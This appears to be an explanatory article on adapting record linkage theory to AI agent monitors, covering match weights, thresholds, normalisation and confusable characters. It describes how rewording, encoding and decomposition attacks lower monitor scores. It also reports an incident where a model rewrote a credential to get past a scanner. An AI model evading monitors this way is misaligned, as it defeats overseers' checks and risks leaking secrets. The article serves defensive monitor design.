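# Record linkage theory and the design of AI monitors that withstand changes of wording, encoding and form

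## What do monitors of AI agents check, and why does wording matter?

An AI monitor is a system that reads what an AI agent writes or proposes to do, then allows it, denies it or flags it for a closer look. Companies that run agents use monitors to catch leaked passwords, dangerous instructions and destructive commands. Each of these can be written in many forms, and a monitor built to catch one form may miss another. Since the 1950s, statisticians have worked on a related problem called record linkage, which is deciding whether two differently written records describe the same person. An everyday use of such matching is sanctions screening, in which a company checks its customers against a government's list of forbidden parties. A case involving Apple shows that a small difference can make a match fail.

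On 24 February 2015 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, listed a Slovenian software company called SIS as a narcotics trafficker. SIS had held a developer agreement with Apple since 2008. Apple ran its screening software over the new entries the same day, and the software found nothing. Apple's records had the name as "SIS DOO", while the list had "SIS d.o.o.", the suffix being the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple went on hosting and selling the company's apps until May 2017. It made 47 payments connected with them while SIS was on the list, and over 54 months it collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded them. Apple paid $466,912 to settle. The legal maximum was about $74 million, but Apple had reported the matter itself and OFAC judged the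 case non-egregious. (The notice prints the list entry once in capitals and once in small letters, so it is not even clear whether the capitals or the full stops defeated the software.)

Apple could have identified SIS by more than its name. It had the company's address, which matched the address on the list. It also had the full name of the majority owner, whom OFAC had listed on the same day, but the name was in the field for account administrators and Apple screened only developers. Within two months SIS had moved some of its apps to a company founded days after the listing. In September 2015 it transferred the rest to another firm, whose owner entered his own bank details. Apple's improved software identified SIS in February 2017, but payments to the company that had received the first apps continued for months. Apple then reconfigured the tool to allow for differences in spelling, capital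 letters and national company suffixes, which fixes the original mismatch. To address the transfers, it also extended its screening to the people and banks that receive the money.

Matching software has improved since then. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared large language models with ordinary fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are. Averaged over a range of realistic settings, the language models cut false alarms by 92% and raised detection by 11% relative to the best fuzzy matcher. A careful firm should no longer miss a match because of a few full stops. But an AI agent's output is far less tidy than names and addresses, which are short and come in labelled fields.

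### Agents, outputs and actions

An AI agent is an AI model equipped to pursue a goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use additional software, known as scaffolding, to connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The agent can then plan and act with much less human oversight. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a language model that runs in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send this message to this address". The result of the call joins the conversation and the loop starts again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, identifies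 the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference from earlier generative models.

Monitors differ in what they read. An output monitor checks text for content that should not be there, and the simplest kind is a filter on what a model produces. An action monitor examines a proposed tool call and assesses what would happen if it ran. For example, a written explanation of how to empty a folder may share most of its words with a command that empties it, but only the command deletes files.

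It also matters whether a monitor can stop an action before it happens. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents as they run, distinguishes events that a monitor only observes from events that hold an operation back until the monitor responds. Coding agents now come with monitors that can hold operations back. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one in which classifiers handle approvals that the user would otherwise have to give. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the one in OpenAI's Codex as a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the coding agent works. OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, says that this reviewer evaluates only requests to cross that boundary and offers no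 deterministic guarantee.

Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and ran 17 monitor configurations over them to measure how much it matters what a monitor is told to judge. Some configurations were framed to judge the content of the conversation and others to judge the agent's action. Many of the transcripts concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email. On these, the action-framed monitors reached an AUC of 0.99 and the content-framed ones 0.52. (The AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The gap is partly due to the test's design. The harmless transcripts contain the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow them, so a monitor that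 judges only the incoming words has almost no way to tell the two apart. However, agents in ordinary use also meet hostile text and refuse to obey it, and a monitor that raised the alarm each time would halt a lot of legitimate work.

### Surface forms and errors

Wording matters for both output monitors and action monitors because the same content or action can appear in many surface forms. A surface form is the characters, words or commands used to express something, as opposed to what it means or does. "The library closes at noon" is a surface form. A paraphrase, such as "The library shuts at midday", gives the same message in other words. An encoding, such as the original sentence in Morse code, keeps the words but changes the symbols. Obfuscation makes something hard to read while it still works, as when a programmer writes a program that displays the sentence but gives every part a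 meaningless name and adds unnecessary steps. A patient reader can recover the message from any of these variants, but a monitor that searches for "closes at noon" may detect the message only in the original.

One response is to convert variants to a canonical form, a single standard version, before comparing them. This is easier for some parts of an agent's activity than for others. The design in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* puts events from different agent frameworks into a common envelope that records the source, kind of event, time and phase, but it does not standardise everything inside the envelope. A monitor that receives these events can reliably detect that an email was sent at 14:05, but it still has to handle whatever wording the email uses.

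A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or denies. Its miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of prohibited items that it lets through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmless actions and 20 prohibited ones, and the monitor denies 30 of the harmless actions and 16 of the prohibited ones. The false positive rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and the miss rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. Because each rate has its own denominator, a change in the base rate (the share of all items that are prohibited before any check) does not by itself change either one. Pramod and colleagues report how much a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate, and avoid measures that vary with the base rate, because misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks.

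Many monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the benchmark just described, a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 at successive points in a transcript and raises a flag the first time the rating reaches the threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer prohibited actions but flags more harmless ones. Changes of wording cause errors by changing the score. If a prohibited action rates 8 in its usual form and 5 in an unfamiliar one, a monitor with a threshold of 6 misses the unfamiliar form, even though the action is just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 5 catches it, but also flags every harmless action that rates 5.

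### Where variants come from

Much variation is accidental. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times on each model, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average sequence similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments (the details an agent fills in, such as names, dates and search terms) overlapped less, at 0.69. The final written answers were identical less than 5% of the time.

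The figure for arguments somewhat overstates the variation in wording, because a step where two runs used different tools counts as no agreement. But differences in arguments were not measurably related to whether the agent completed the task, and Yagubyan gives the example of "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. This is nearly the same as the Apple mismatch, and it arose without anyone trying to hide anything. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs and also found variation, with four models producing an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions for the same task. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be more consistent, but the designer of a monitor would be unwise to count on it.

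A user can also disguise a request on purpose by paraphrasing it, encoding it, or using what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, which divides a harmful goal among several innocuous requests. In their benchmark, the number of parts ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. Because only the whole series is a variant of the prohibited request, a monitor that reads the messages one at a time cannot recognise it. Action-framed monitors still distinguished transcripts of these attacks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at raising its flag at the right time, after the agent had first committed to something harmful and before it had carried out the whole goal. Prompt injection is similar with respect to wording, because a person outside the agent again chooses the words.

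The remaining source is the agent, which may reword its output or action after a monitor stops it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a scanner for authentication tokens (strings that work as passwords between programs) stopped a model, which then changed how it wrote the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. The model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI paused access after this and similar incidents, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. The model's statements made this episode easy to diagnose, but a monitor that depended on such statements would fail against an agent that did not reveal its purpose.

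### How close is the comparison with record linkage?

Record linkage is the practice of deciding which records refer to the same person or thing when they share no reliable ID number. For example, a hospital may list "Catherine O'Neill, born 4 March 1961" while a register of deaths lists "Oneil, Kate, 4.3.61". Halbert Dunn described the task in 1946, Howard Newcombe put it on a probabilistic basis in 1959, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a formal rule in 1969. Their rule has two thresholds and leaves pairs that score between them to a clerk. Linkers compare records field by field, and agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one because two different people seldom share a rare surname. Comparing every pair takes too long in large files, so linkers use "blocking", which means they compare only records that share some key, such as a postcode, and treat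 all other pairs as non-matches without comparing them. This sense of "blocking" is unrelated to stopping an action.

The monitoring task closest to record linkage is recognising a known item, such as a particular credential that must not leave the company or an address on a sanctions list. The monitor has to decide whether a string in the agent's output refers to the same thing as a record on file. A scanner that searches for one specific token is therefore performing linkage, but one that searches for anything shaped like a token is recognising a class.

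The comparison with record linkage fits less well when a monitor must recognise a member of a prohibited class, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon, because there is no second record. Guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard do this by labelling text "safe" or "unsafe" according to a written policy. A designer can partly restore the comparison by collecting known examples to serve as records and measuring how closely a new text resembles them. However, a monitor that passes a prohibited text because it resembles no collected example has made an error, whereas a linkage program is right to leave a person unlinked if they are absent from the register. Pramod and colleagues consider the set of harmful intents unknowable in advance, and any written safety specification therefore incomplete. The guard models they tested had no category for an agent that obeys a planted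 instruction.

Judging whether the user authorised an action is even less like record linkage. The same command may be proper in one session and forbidden in another, so a monitor cannot settle the question by examining the command's form, however carefully. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly took something in the session for consent. The monitor has to compare the instruction with the action, but it is checking whether one permits the other, not whether they are the same. If records A and B describe one woman, and B and C describe one woman, then A and C do as well. Permission does not extend in this way, since a user who has approved the deletion of two files has said nothing about a third. The wording that causes trouble is also often the user's own, because someone who asks an agent to "tidy up" a project has not said what it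 may delete.

The analogy with record linkage is also strained for all of these tasks because linkage was developed to handle typing errors, nicknames and changes of address, and people in a register do not usually choose their spelling to defeat the matcher. Much of its theory can still be useful for a monitor that never compares two records, since any monitor that uses a score needs a threshold and a way to handle doubtful cases. The pairings below are a starting vocabulary, and some are looser than others.

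| Record linkage | Monitoring of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Two differently written records of one person | Two variants of one content or action |
| Standardising names and dates before comparison | Reducing variants to a canonical form |
| Comparison vector: the agreements and disagreements found field by field | The features a monitor takes into account, such as the tool, the destination and the words |
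| Match weight: the evidence from all fields, added up | Suspicion score |
| Possible link: a pair whose weight lies between the two thresholds | An item too doubtful to allow or deny outright |
| Clerical review | Examination by a person or by a slower, better model |
| Blocking | Checking only some items, such as actions that cross a boundary |
| False match and missed match | False positive and miss |

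## How does record linkage decide that two records match?

A linkage program turns each agreement or disagreement between two records into a number, adds up the numbers and checks the total against two thresholds. Statisticians took more than twenty years to arrive at this procedure. Dunn, who headed the US National Office of Vital Statistics, introduced the term "record linkage" in 1946. According to *Data Linkage in Australia*, he imagined a "Book of Life" for each person, whose pages somebody had to gather into one volume. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, point out that Dunn saw this as a problem of logistics, which a widely used birth certificate number would solve. Offices did not share such a number, so Newcombe, Kennedy and their colleagues in Canada used names, birthplaces and ages instead. *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959) describes how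 they used a computer to link births to the parents' marriages by calculating odds. Fellegi and Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, then gave the method a general theory and a proof in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

Newcombe's team had records of 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 and 114,471 marriages from the ten years up to 1955. No item in the records was wholly reliable. Among linked pairs that involved a live birth, about 10% disagreed on something, such as the spelling of a surname. The team therefore gave each agreement a weight, with larger weights for rarer values. Agreement that the husband was born in Switzerland and the wife in New Zealand counted for much more than agreement that both were born in British Columbia.

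The team calculated the weight of an agreement by dividing its frequency in linked pairs by its frequency in pairs brought together by accident, then taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Each unit doubles the odds, so four units correspond to odds of 16 to 1 and ten units to about 1,000 to 1. For an initial or a birthplace, the weight can be estimated from how common it is. If a share p of people have a certain birthplace, true pairs agree on it with a frequency of about p and accidental pairs with a frequency of about p², so the weight is −log₂ p. Agreement on a birthplace that half the population shares has a weight of one unit, and agreement on one that a thousandth of the population shares has a weight of about ten.

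The method found about 98.3% of the possible linkages, and about 0.7% of its links were spurious. Comparing more fields greatly reduced errors: in a sample of 2,174 linkages, spurious links due to a lack of identifying information fell from 1.2% to 0.23% when the computer used ages. When the total lay between −10 and +10, Newcombe and colleagues checked the full Christian names on the original registration forms, an early case of clerical review.

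### The rule of 1969

Fellegi and Sunter pair every record in one file with every record in another. A pair is a match if both records describe the same person, and a non-match otherwise. For each pair, the program compares the fields and lists the results in a comparison vector, such as "surname agrees, birth year agrees, postcode disagrees". The entries can be more detailed, such as "surname agrees and is Brown".

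Each comparison vector has two probabilities. Its m-probability is the chance of seeing it when the pair is a match, and its u-probability is the chance of seeing it when the pair is a non-match. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's Splink linkage software, describes m for agreement on a single field as largely a measure of data quality, and u as a measure of coincidence. For example, m is low for date of birth if clerks often mistype it, and u is high for sex because many people share the same value.

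The ratio m/u expresses how strongly the vector favours a match. A ratio of 50 means that the vector is fifty times as common among matches as among non-matches. The match weight is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive when the evidence favours a match and negative when it favours a non-match. If the fields are independent in a sense explained below, the ratios for the separate fields multiply, and so their logarithms add:

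weight of a field that agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight of a field that disagrees = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Fellegi and Sunter assume that a blank is equally likely for matches and non-matches, so a field that is blank on either record gets a weight of zero. A disagreement, by contrast, counts against a match.

The program then compares the pair's total weight with two thresholds. It links the pair if the weight is above the upper threshold and declares a non-link if it is below the lower one. Anything in between is a possible link, which goes to clerical review. The rule can mistakenly link a non-match or reject a match. The user chooses a tolerable rate for each error, and these rates determine the two thresholds.

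### A worked example

Suppose that two files have three fields in common, with the following invented values.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.97 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −5.0 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

A pair that agrees on everything scores about 21.8. If a clerk has misspelt the surname on one record, a program that compares surnames letter by letter counts them as disagreeing. The pair loses the 6.6 units it would have gained and another 4.3, halving its score to about 10.9. This drop divides the odds of a match by about 1,900. Most modern programs reduce the penalty by giving partial credit for similar strings.

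The postcode has the largest weight for agreement and the smallest penalty for disagreement. Two strangers seldom share a postcode, but people move house, so a fifth of true matches disagree on it. In general, the weight for agreement depends mostly on u, and the penalty for disagreement depends mostly on m. Cleaner data therefore increase the penalty for a variant. If m for surnames rose from 0.95 to 0.99, a misspelling would lower the score by 13.3 units, because misspellings would be rarer among true matches.

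With three fields there are only eight possible comparison vectors, and they can all be put in order.

| Fields that agree | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 73.7% | 0.00002% | 21.8 |
| Surname and postcode | 2.3% | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| Birth year and postcode | 3.9% | 0.002% | 10.9 |
| Surname and birth year | 18.4% | 0.020% | 9.8 |
| Postcode only | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.3 |
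| Surname only | 0.6% | 0.98% | −0.8 |
| Birth year only | 1.0% | 1.98% | −1.0 |
| None | 0.03% | 96.9% | −11.7 |

With thresholds at +5 and −5, the program links the first four kinds of pair and rejects the last. It wrongly links about 0.02% of non-matches and wrongly rejects 0.03% of matches. A clerk reviews the other three kinds, which make up 1.7% of matches and 3.1% of non-matches.

### What the theorem guarantees

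Fellegi and Sunter's theorem concerns the size of that undecided group. Fix the rate at which non-matches become links and the rate at which matches become non-links. Among all rules that use the same comparison vectors and have those two error rates, the rule that ranks the vectors by m/u and cuts the ranking at two points leaves the smallest share of pairs undecided. (To hit the chosen rates exactly, the rule may have to decide at random for a vector that falls right on a threshold. A user who picks the thresholds first can avoid this, and the rule is then the best one at whatever error rates result.)

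The table shows why no other ranking does better. Linking the pairs that agree on surname and birth year wrongly links 0.020% of non-matches and correctly links 18.4% of matches. If the program instead accepted the same number of false links among pairs that agree on postcode only, it could link about one in five of those pairs, which would correctly link about 0.02% of matches. Nearly all of the 18.4% would then have to go to a clerk. Any departure from the ranking likewise produces fewer true links for the same number of false ones.

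The argument is closely related to a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. They showed that, for a given rate of false alarms, the test that detects the most true cases compares the likelihood ratio (the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability under the other) with a threshold. Fellegi and Sunter note that they could recast their theory in these terms, "although somewhat awkwardly". A link would reject the hypothesis that the pair is a non-match, and a non-link would reject the hypothesis that it is a match. With only one threshold there is no undecided group, and the method becomes an application of the lemma, as Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) observe in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*.

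The base rate, here the share of all pairs that are matches, does not appear in the theorem because neither error rate depends on it. The proof also shows that the rule leaves the fewest matches undecided and, separately, the fewest non-matches, so it is the best rule whatever the base rate. Fellegi and Sunter add that the base rate would matter if one wanted to minimise the total number of errors or their cost.

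The base rate does matter when calculating the probability that a particular pair is a match. Splink includes it as a separate starting weight. If two files of 10,000 people each have 5,000 people in common, one pair in 20,000 is a match, and the starting weight is −14.3. In the example, full agreement then gives a match probability of 99.5%, while agreement on everything except a misspelt surname gives about 9%.

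The US Census of Agriculture provides some evidence of how well the method works in practice. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* (1993) compares how the Census Bureau removed duplicates from a mailing list of six million records in 1987 and 1992. In 1987 the Bureau used improvised rules, which identified 6.6% of the records as duplicates and left 28.9% for clerks, who spent 14,000 hours on them. In 1992 it used software based on Fellegi and Sunter's model, which identified 12.8% as duplicates and left 19.7% for clerks, who spent 6,500 hours on them. The new software also handled typing errors better, so not all of the improvement came from the model.

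The guarantee has limits that matter for monitors. It covers only rules that use the same comparison vectors, so if a program records "Smith" and "Smyth" as a plain disagreement, even the best possible rule cannot use their similarity. It also assumes that m and u are correct. Finally, it treats every pair separately, even though one match can rule out another. As Binette and Steorts note, one birth cannot result from two different marriages. A monitor that scores each action separately makes a similar simplification, which leaves it open to decomposition attacks.

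### When fields are not independent

Adding up the weights is correct only if the fields are independent given match status. Among matches, an error in the surname must not make an error in the address more likely, and among non-matches, a chance agreement on surname must not make a chance agreement on address more likely. Fellegi and Sunter do not assume independence across all record pairs, where agreements occur together because matches tend to agree on everything.

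Fellegi and Sunter assumed that fields are conditionally independent for practical reasons. Ten fields that can each agree or disagree produce 1,024 comparison vectors, and estimating m and u for every one would take an enormous amount of data. With independence, twenty weights are enough, one for agreement and one for disagreement on each field. Computer scientists call the same simplification "naive Bayes".

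When the assumption is false, the program counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the worked example also had a city field, with m at 0.90 and u at 0.05. Agreement on it would add 4.2 units. But the postcode almost completely determines the city, and Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives the pair as an example of correlated columns. Two records that agree on the postcode will also agree on the city, whether or not they describe the same person, so the correct extra weight is about zero and the program would overstate the odds of a match 18-fold.

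Real files contain many such dependencies. First names and surnames both vary with ethnicity, so two strangers who share one are more likely to share the other. Households are a bigger problem. Winkler reports that in one set of files the departures from independence were moderate among matches but dramatic among non-matches, because spouses or siblings lived at the same address.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust" to such departures as long as the files held enough identifying information. This seems right for the ranking of pairs but too optimistic for the error rates. Double counting can leave most true matches at the top of the list while making their probabilities badly wrong. According to Binette and Steorts, users often do not attain the error rates the model predicts, and in one match involving the 1990 US census, users set the thresholds by looking through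 lists of candidate pairs.

Statisticians can add terms to a linkage model for pairs of fields that tend to agree together. On simulated data, Resnick's *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (2017) found that this improved the fit between predicted and actual match rates only slightly, from an R² of 0.968 to 0.974. The files may not contain enough information to estimate the extra terms. Dasylva and colleagues found that in fifty years only a handful of studies had used such models successfully without labelled pairs.

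### Estimating m and u without labels

When the matching pairs are already known, m and u can be found by counting, but usually nobody knows which pairs match. The u-probabilities are easier to estimate because nearly all the pairs from two large files are non-matches, so the rate at which random pairs agree on a field approximates u well. The first of Fellegi and Sunter's two methods estimates m by combining the known frequencies of names with prior knowledge of how often clerks make mistakes.

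Their other method needs only the files. Three fields produce eight comparison vectors, and we can count how often each occurs. Because the eight shares add up to one, the counts give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u, and the proportion of pairs that match. We can solve the equations if we assume that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Any tendency for agreements to occur together across all pairs must then come from mixing the two groups, and we can use it to work out how large and how different the groups are.

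For more than three fields, programs generally use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with guesses for m and u and calculates from them the probability that each pair is a match. It then recalculates m and u, weighting each pair by that probability, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Estimation without labelled pairs can be very accurate when its assumptions hold. Resnick applied a different fitting procedure to 1.25 million simulated pairs with independent fields, and every estimate of m and u was within 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

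On real data, the algorithm may split record pairs into two groups other than matches and non-matches. When Winkler applied it to names and addresses, it tended to separate pairs with the same address from pairs with different addresses, so a husband's and wife's records would be grouped with the true matches. Adding a third group, for different people at the same address, gave better estimates.

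The estimates also go out of date. Fellegi and Sunter allow users to reuse weights on new files only if the files come from the same populations and the processes that generate the records have not changed. Winkler, in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011), reports that the best values for a city and its suburbs differed so much that the 1990 census needed separate estimates for 457 regions. During that work, clerical review suddenly increased in three regions because two keypunchers had found a way around the checks on year of birth, and the program could not compare the records they entered on age.

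### Adding up signals in an action monitor

A monitor that combines several checks can use the same arithmetic. In this invented example, a company wants to stop its coding agents from sending credentials to outsiders. Whenever an agent proposes to send data, the monitor checks three signals. For each signal, m is the share of prohibited actions that show it, and u is the share of harmless actions that show it.

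| Signal | m | u | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has opened a file of credentials in this session | 0.70 | 0.02 | +5.1 | −1.7 |
| The destination is new to the project | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| A scanner recognises a credential in the outgoing text | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |

Suppose the monitor denies actions that score above 10, allows those below 3 and sends the rest to a reviewer. An action with all three signals scores 18.9, so the monitor denies it. A harmless upload to a new destination scores −1.0, so the monitor allows it. If an agent sends a credential in a form that the scanner does not recognise, the score falls by 13.1 to 5.8. The missed credential is the equivalent of the misspelt surname. The scanner alone would have allowed the action, but the other two signals do not depend on how the agent writes the credential, and they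 keep the score high enough for review.

The monitor should also treat unreadable data as record linkage treats a blank field. If the scanner cannot read the outgoing data at all, it has not found the data clean, so the monitor should not subtract 3.3. The weight should be zero if prohibited and harmless data are equally likely to be unreadable, and positive if prohibited data are more likely to be unreadable.

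A monitor that consists of one language model reads its whole input and returns a single rating, rather than adding up weights like this. The theorem still limits its performance, since no rating can separate prohibited from harmless actions better than the true likelihood ratio for the same input.

Double counting is as much of a danger here as in record linkage, and it can cause misses as well as false alarms. Suppose the company adds a second scanner that searches for the same strings as the first. When the agent writes a credential in an unfamiliar form, both scanners find nothing, and the monitor subtracts 3.3 twice. The second subtraction lowers the score from 5.8 to 2.5, so the monitor allows an action that it would have sent to a reviewer before the second scanner was added.

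Using several AI models as judges does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula estimates the number of independent votes that k judges provide as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), which gives 2.2 for this panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for independent judges of the same quality. By the same formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any group of interchangeable judges whose errors remain positively correlated. The task was not monitoring, and newer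 models may make different mistakes, but a designer should measure the correlation before using a panel.

Better ways of combining votes can recover some of the loss. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, combined the votes of six models on whether online comments were toxic. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right 72% of the time, and a model that allowed for dependence was right 79% of the time. The gains were similar on two other tasks. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, but those methods were accuracy-weighted voting and a classic technique that assumes independent errors, so the two results are compatible.

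Balasubramanian and colleagues also show that if the judges depend on one another in the same way for both kinds of item, the best rule is still a weighted sum, although the weights and threshold need correcting. If the dependence differs between the two kinds, the best rule also needs terms for pairs of judges. Winkler's households show that this difference can be large in record linkage. A large difference is also plausible in monitoring, because one change of form can make several text-based checks miss the same prohibited action, while their occasional false alarms on harmless actions may have unrelated causes.

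Both m and u are harder to estimate for a monitor than for record linkage, especially m. A company can estimate u from its logs, because nearly all logged actions are harmless, but it must do so again whenever a new model changes how its agents normally work. To estimate m, it needs examples of prohibited actions. Real examples are rare, and most known ones were caught by some monitor, which makes the existing signals look more reliable than they are. Examples written by testers may not resemble what agents do. Estimation without labels is unlikely to help much, because when prohibited actions are very rare, an algorithm that looks for two groups may well separate database work from email, for example, rather than prohibited actions from harmless ones.

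Small samples alone cause a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose that the company knows of 20 prohibited actions and that the scanner recognised the credential in 18 of them. The estimate of m is 0.90, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. Over this range, the weight for a recognised credential changes little, from 9.4 to 9.9, but the weight for an unrecognised one falls from about −1.7 to about −6.3. If m is 0.68, the disguised credential in the example scores about 7.5 and goes to a reviewer, but if m is 0.99, it scores just under 3 and the monitor allows it.

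More examples would narrow the interval only while m stays the same. Fellegi and Sunter's condition for reusing weights is that the processes generating the records have not changed, and this condition fails when an agent responds to the monitor. In the incident that OpenAI reported, the model rewrote a credential after a scanner had stopped it, so a value of m measured on first attempts would not have applied to the next one. A designer can allow for this by setting m low for any signal that depends on wording. With m at 0.5 instead of 0.9, a recognised credential still adds 9.0 units, and a scan that finds nothing subtracts only 1.0.

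## How are variant spellings handled, in names and in AI outputs?

Setting m low reduces the damage when a monitor fails to recognise a reworded credential, but doesn't help the monitor recognise it. Record linkers make comparisons depend less on spelling by rewriting names in a standard form, coding them by sound, measuring how similar two spellings are and keeping lists of known aliases. Each method has a counterpart for the text and commands that AI agents produce.

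### Standardising and parsing

Linkers usually start by converting names to one case, removing punctuation and replacing the variants of common words with a single spelling. In Winkler's 1993 examples, "Corporation" becomes "CORP" and "Limited" becomes "LTD". Some replacements are guesses. A program may change "Bobbie" to "Robert", but Bobbie may be a woman whose legal name is Roberta. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. Allen and Hatfield point out that "St." can stand for "Street" or "Saint", so a rule that always expands it to "Street" would turn St. Mary's Lane into Street Mary's Lane.

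The program then parses each name or address, splitting it into labelled parts. Winkler considers this the most important part of computerised linkage, because a program cannot compare two surnames until it has found them. "John A Smith" and "Smith Dairy Farm" look quite different as whole strings, but the program can compare them once a parser has picked out "Smith" in both.

Text from AI agents needs similar preparation. Computers store text as Unicode numbers, and some characters can be stored in more than one way. An é can be a single character, or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen, but a program that compares the numbers treats them as different. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same sequence. A stronger version, compatibility normalisation, also replaces characters that differ mainly in presentation, such as the full-width Latin letters used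 in East Asian typesetting, with ordinary ones.

Agents also use standard encodings for everyday purposes. Web addresses use "%20" for a space, and email programs convert attachments to Base64, which represents any file with 64 plain characters. These encodings have published rules, so a monitor can reverse them and check both the original and the decoded text. It should decode exactly as the receiving program will, or it may check different text from what that program reads. A monitor also cannot always tell which text is encoded. Every four-letter English word is valid Base64, so a monitor that decodes everything it can will produce a lot of gibberish and must test whether each result makes sense.

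A command needs parsing for the same reason as an address. On Linux, "rm -rf build", "rm -r -f ./build" and "rm --recursive --force build" all delete a folder called "build" without asking for confirmation. A parser can reduce them to one record, which lists the operation (delete), the full path of the folder, the scope (everything inside it) and whether the program asks for confirmation. The monitor then compares records instead of strings. The parser needs the agent's current folder to fill in the full path, so the same string can produce different records in different sessions. If the command runs a script, the monitor also has to determine what the script does, and no program can do this for every script. The monitor could instead run the command on a disposable copy of the system and record which files change, although this shows only what happens in that one run.

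### Codes for sound and appearance

Standardising does not help with "Smith" and "Smyth", which are both correct spellings. In the early twentieth century Robert Russell and Margaret Odell developed Soundex, a code that gives the same value to many surnames that sound alike. The National Archives' *The Soundex Indexing System* sets out the rules for searching US census records. The code starts with the first letter of the name. Each later consonant then becomes a digit:

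| Consonants | Become |
|---|---|
| B, F, P and V | 1 |
| C, G, J and K, as well as Q, S, X and Z | 2 |
| D and T | 3 |
| L | 4 |
| M and N | 5 |
| R | 6 |

After the first letter, the coder ignores A, E, I, O, U, H, W and Y. When neighbouring letters share a digit, the coder writes it once. The code stops after three digits, and zeros fill any places left over.

Soundex codes "Robert" as R163 by keeping the R, ignoring the o and e, and turning b into 1, r into 6 and t into 3. "Rupert" gets the same code because p also becomes 1, so Soundex merges two different names. It also separates spellings of the same name. In "Catherine", the t, r and n become 3, 6 and 5, which gives C365, but "Katherine" becomes K365 because Soundex keeps the first letter. A code devised for New York State in 1970 avoids this particular split by changing an initial K to C.

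There are only 6,734 possible Soundex codes, far fewer than the surnames in a large country, which means many different surnames must share a code. Soundex also cannot match most nicknames to full names. The hospital's "Catherine O'Neill" and the register's "Oneil, Kate" have the same surname code, O540, but "Catherine" is C365 and "Kate" is K300.

The nearest counterpart for computer text groups characters by appearance. Unicode Technical Standard 39 includes a table of confusable characters, such as the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Normalisation does not convert one into the other because they are different letters. To compare two strings, a program computes a "skeleton" for each. It separates letters from their accents, drops invisible characters, and replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes. The strings are confusable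 if their skeletons are identical.

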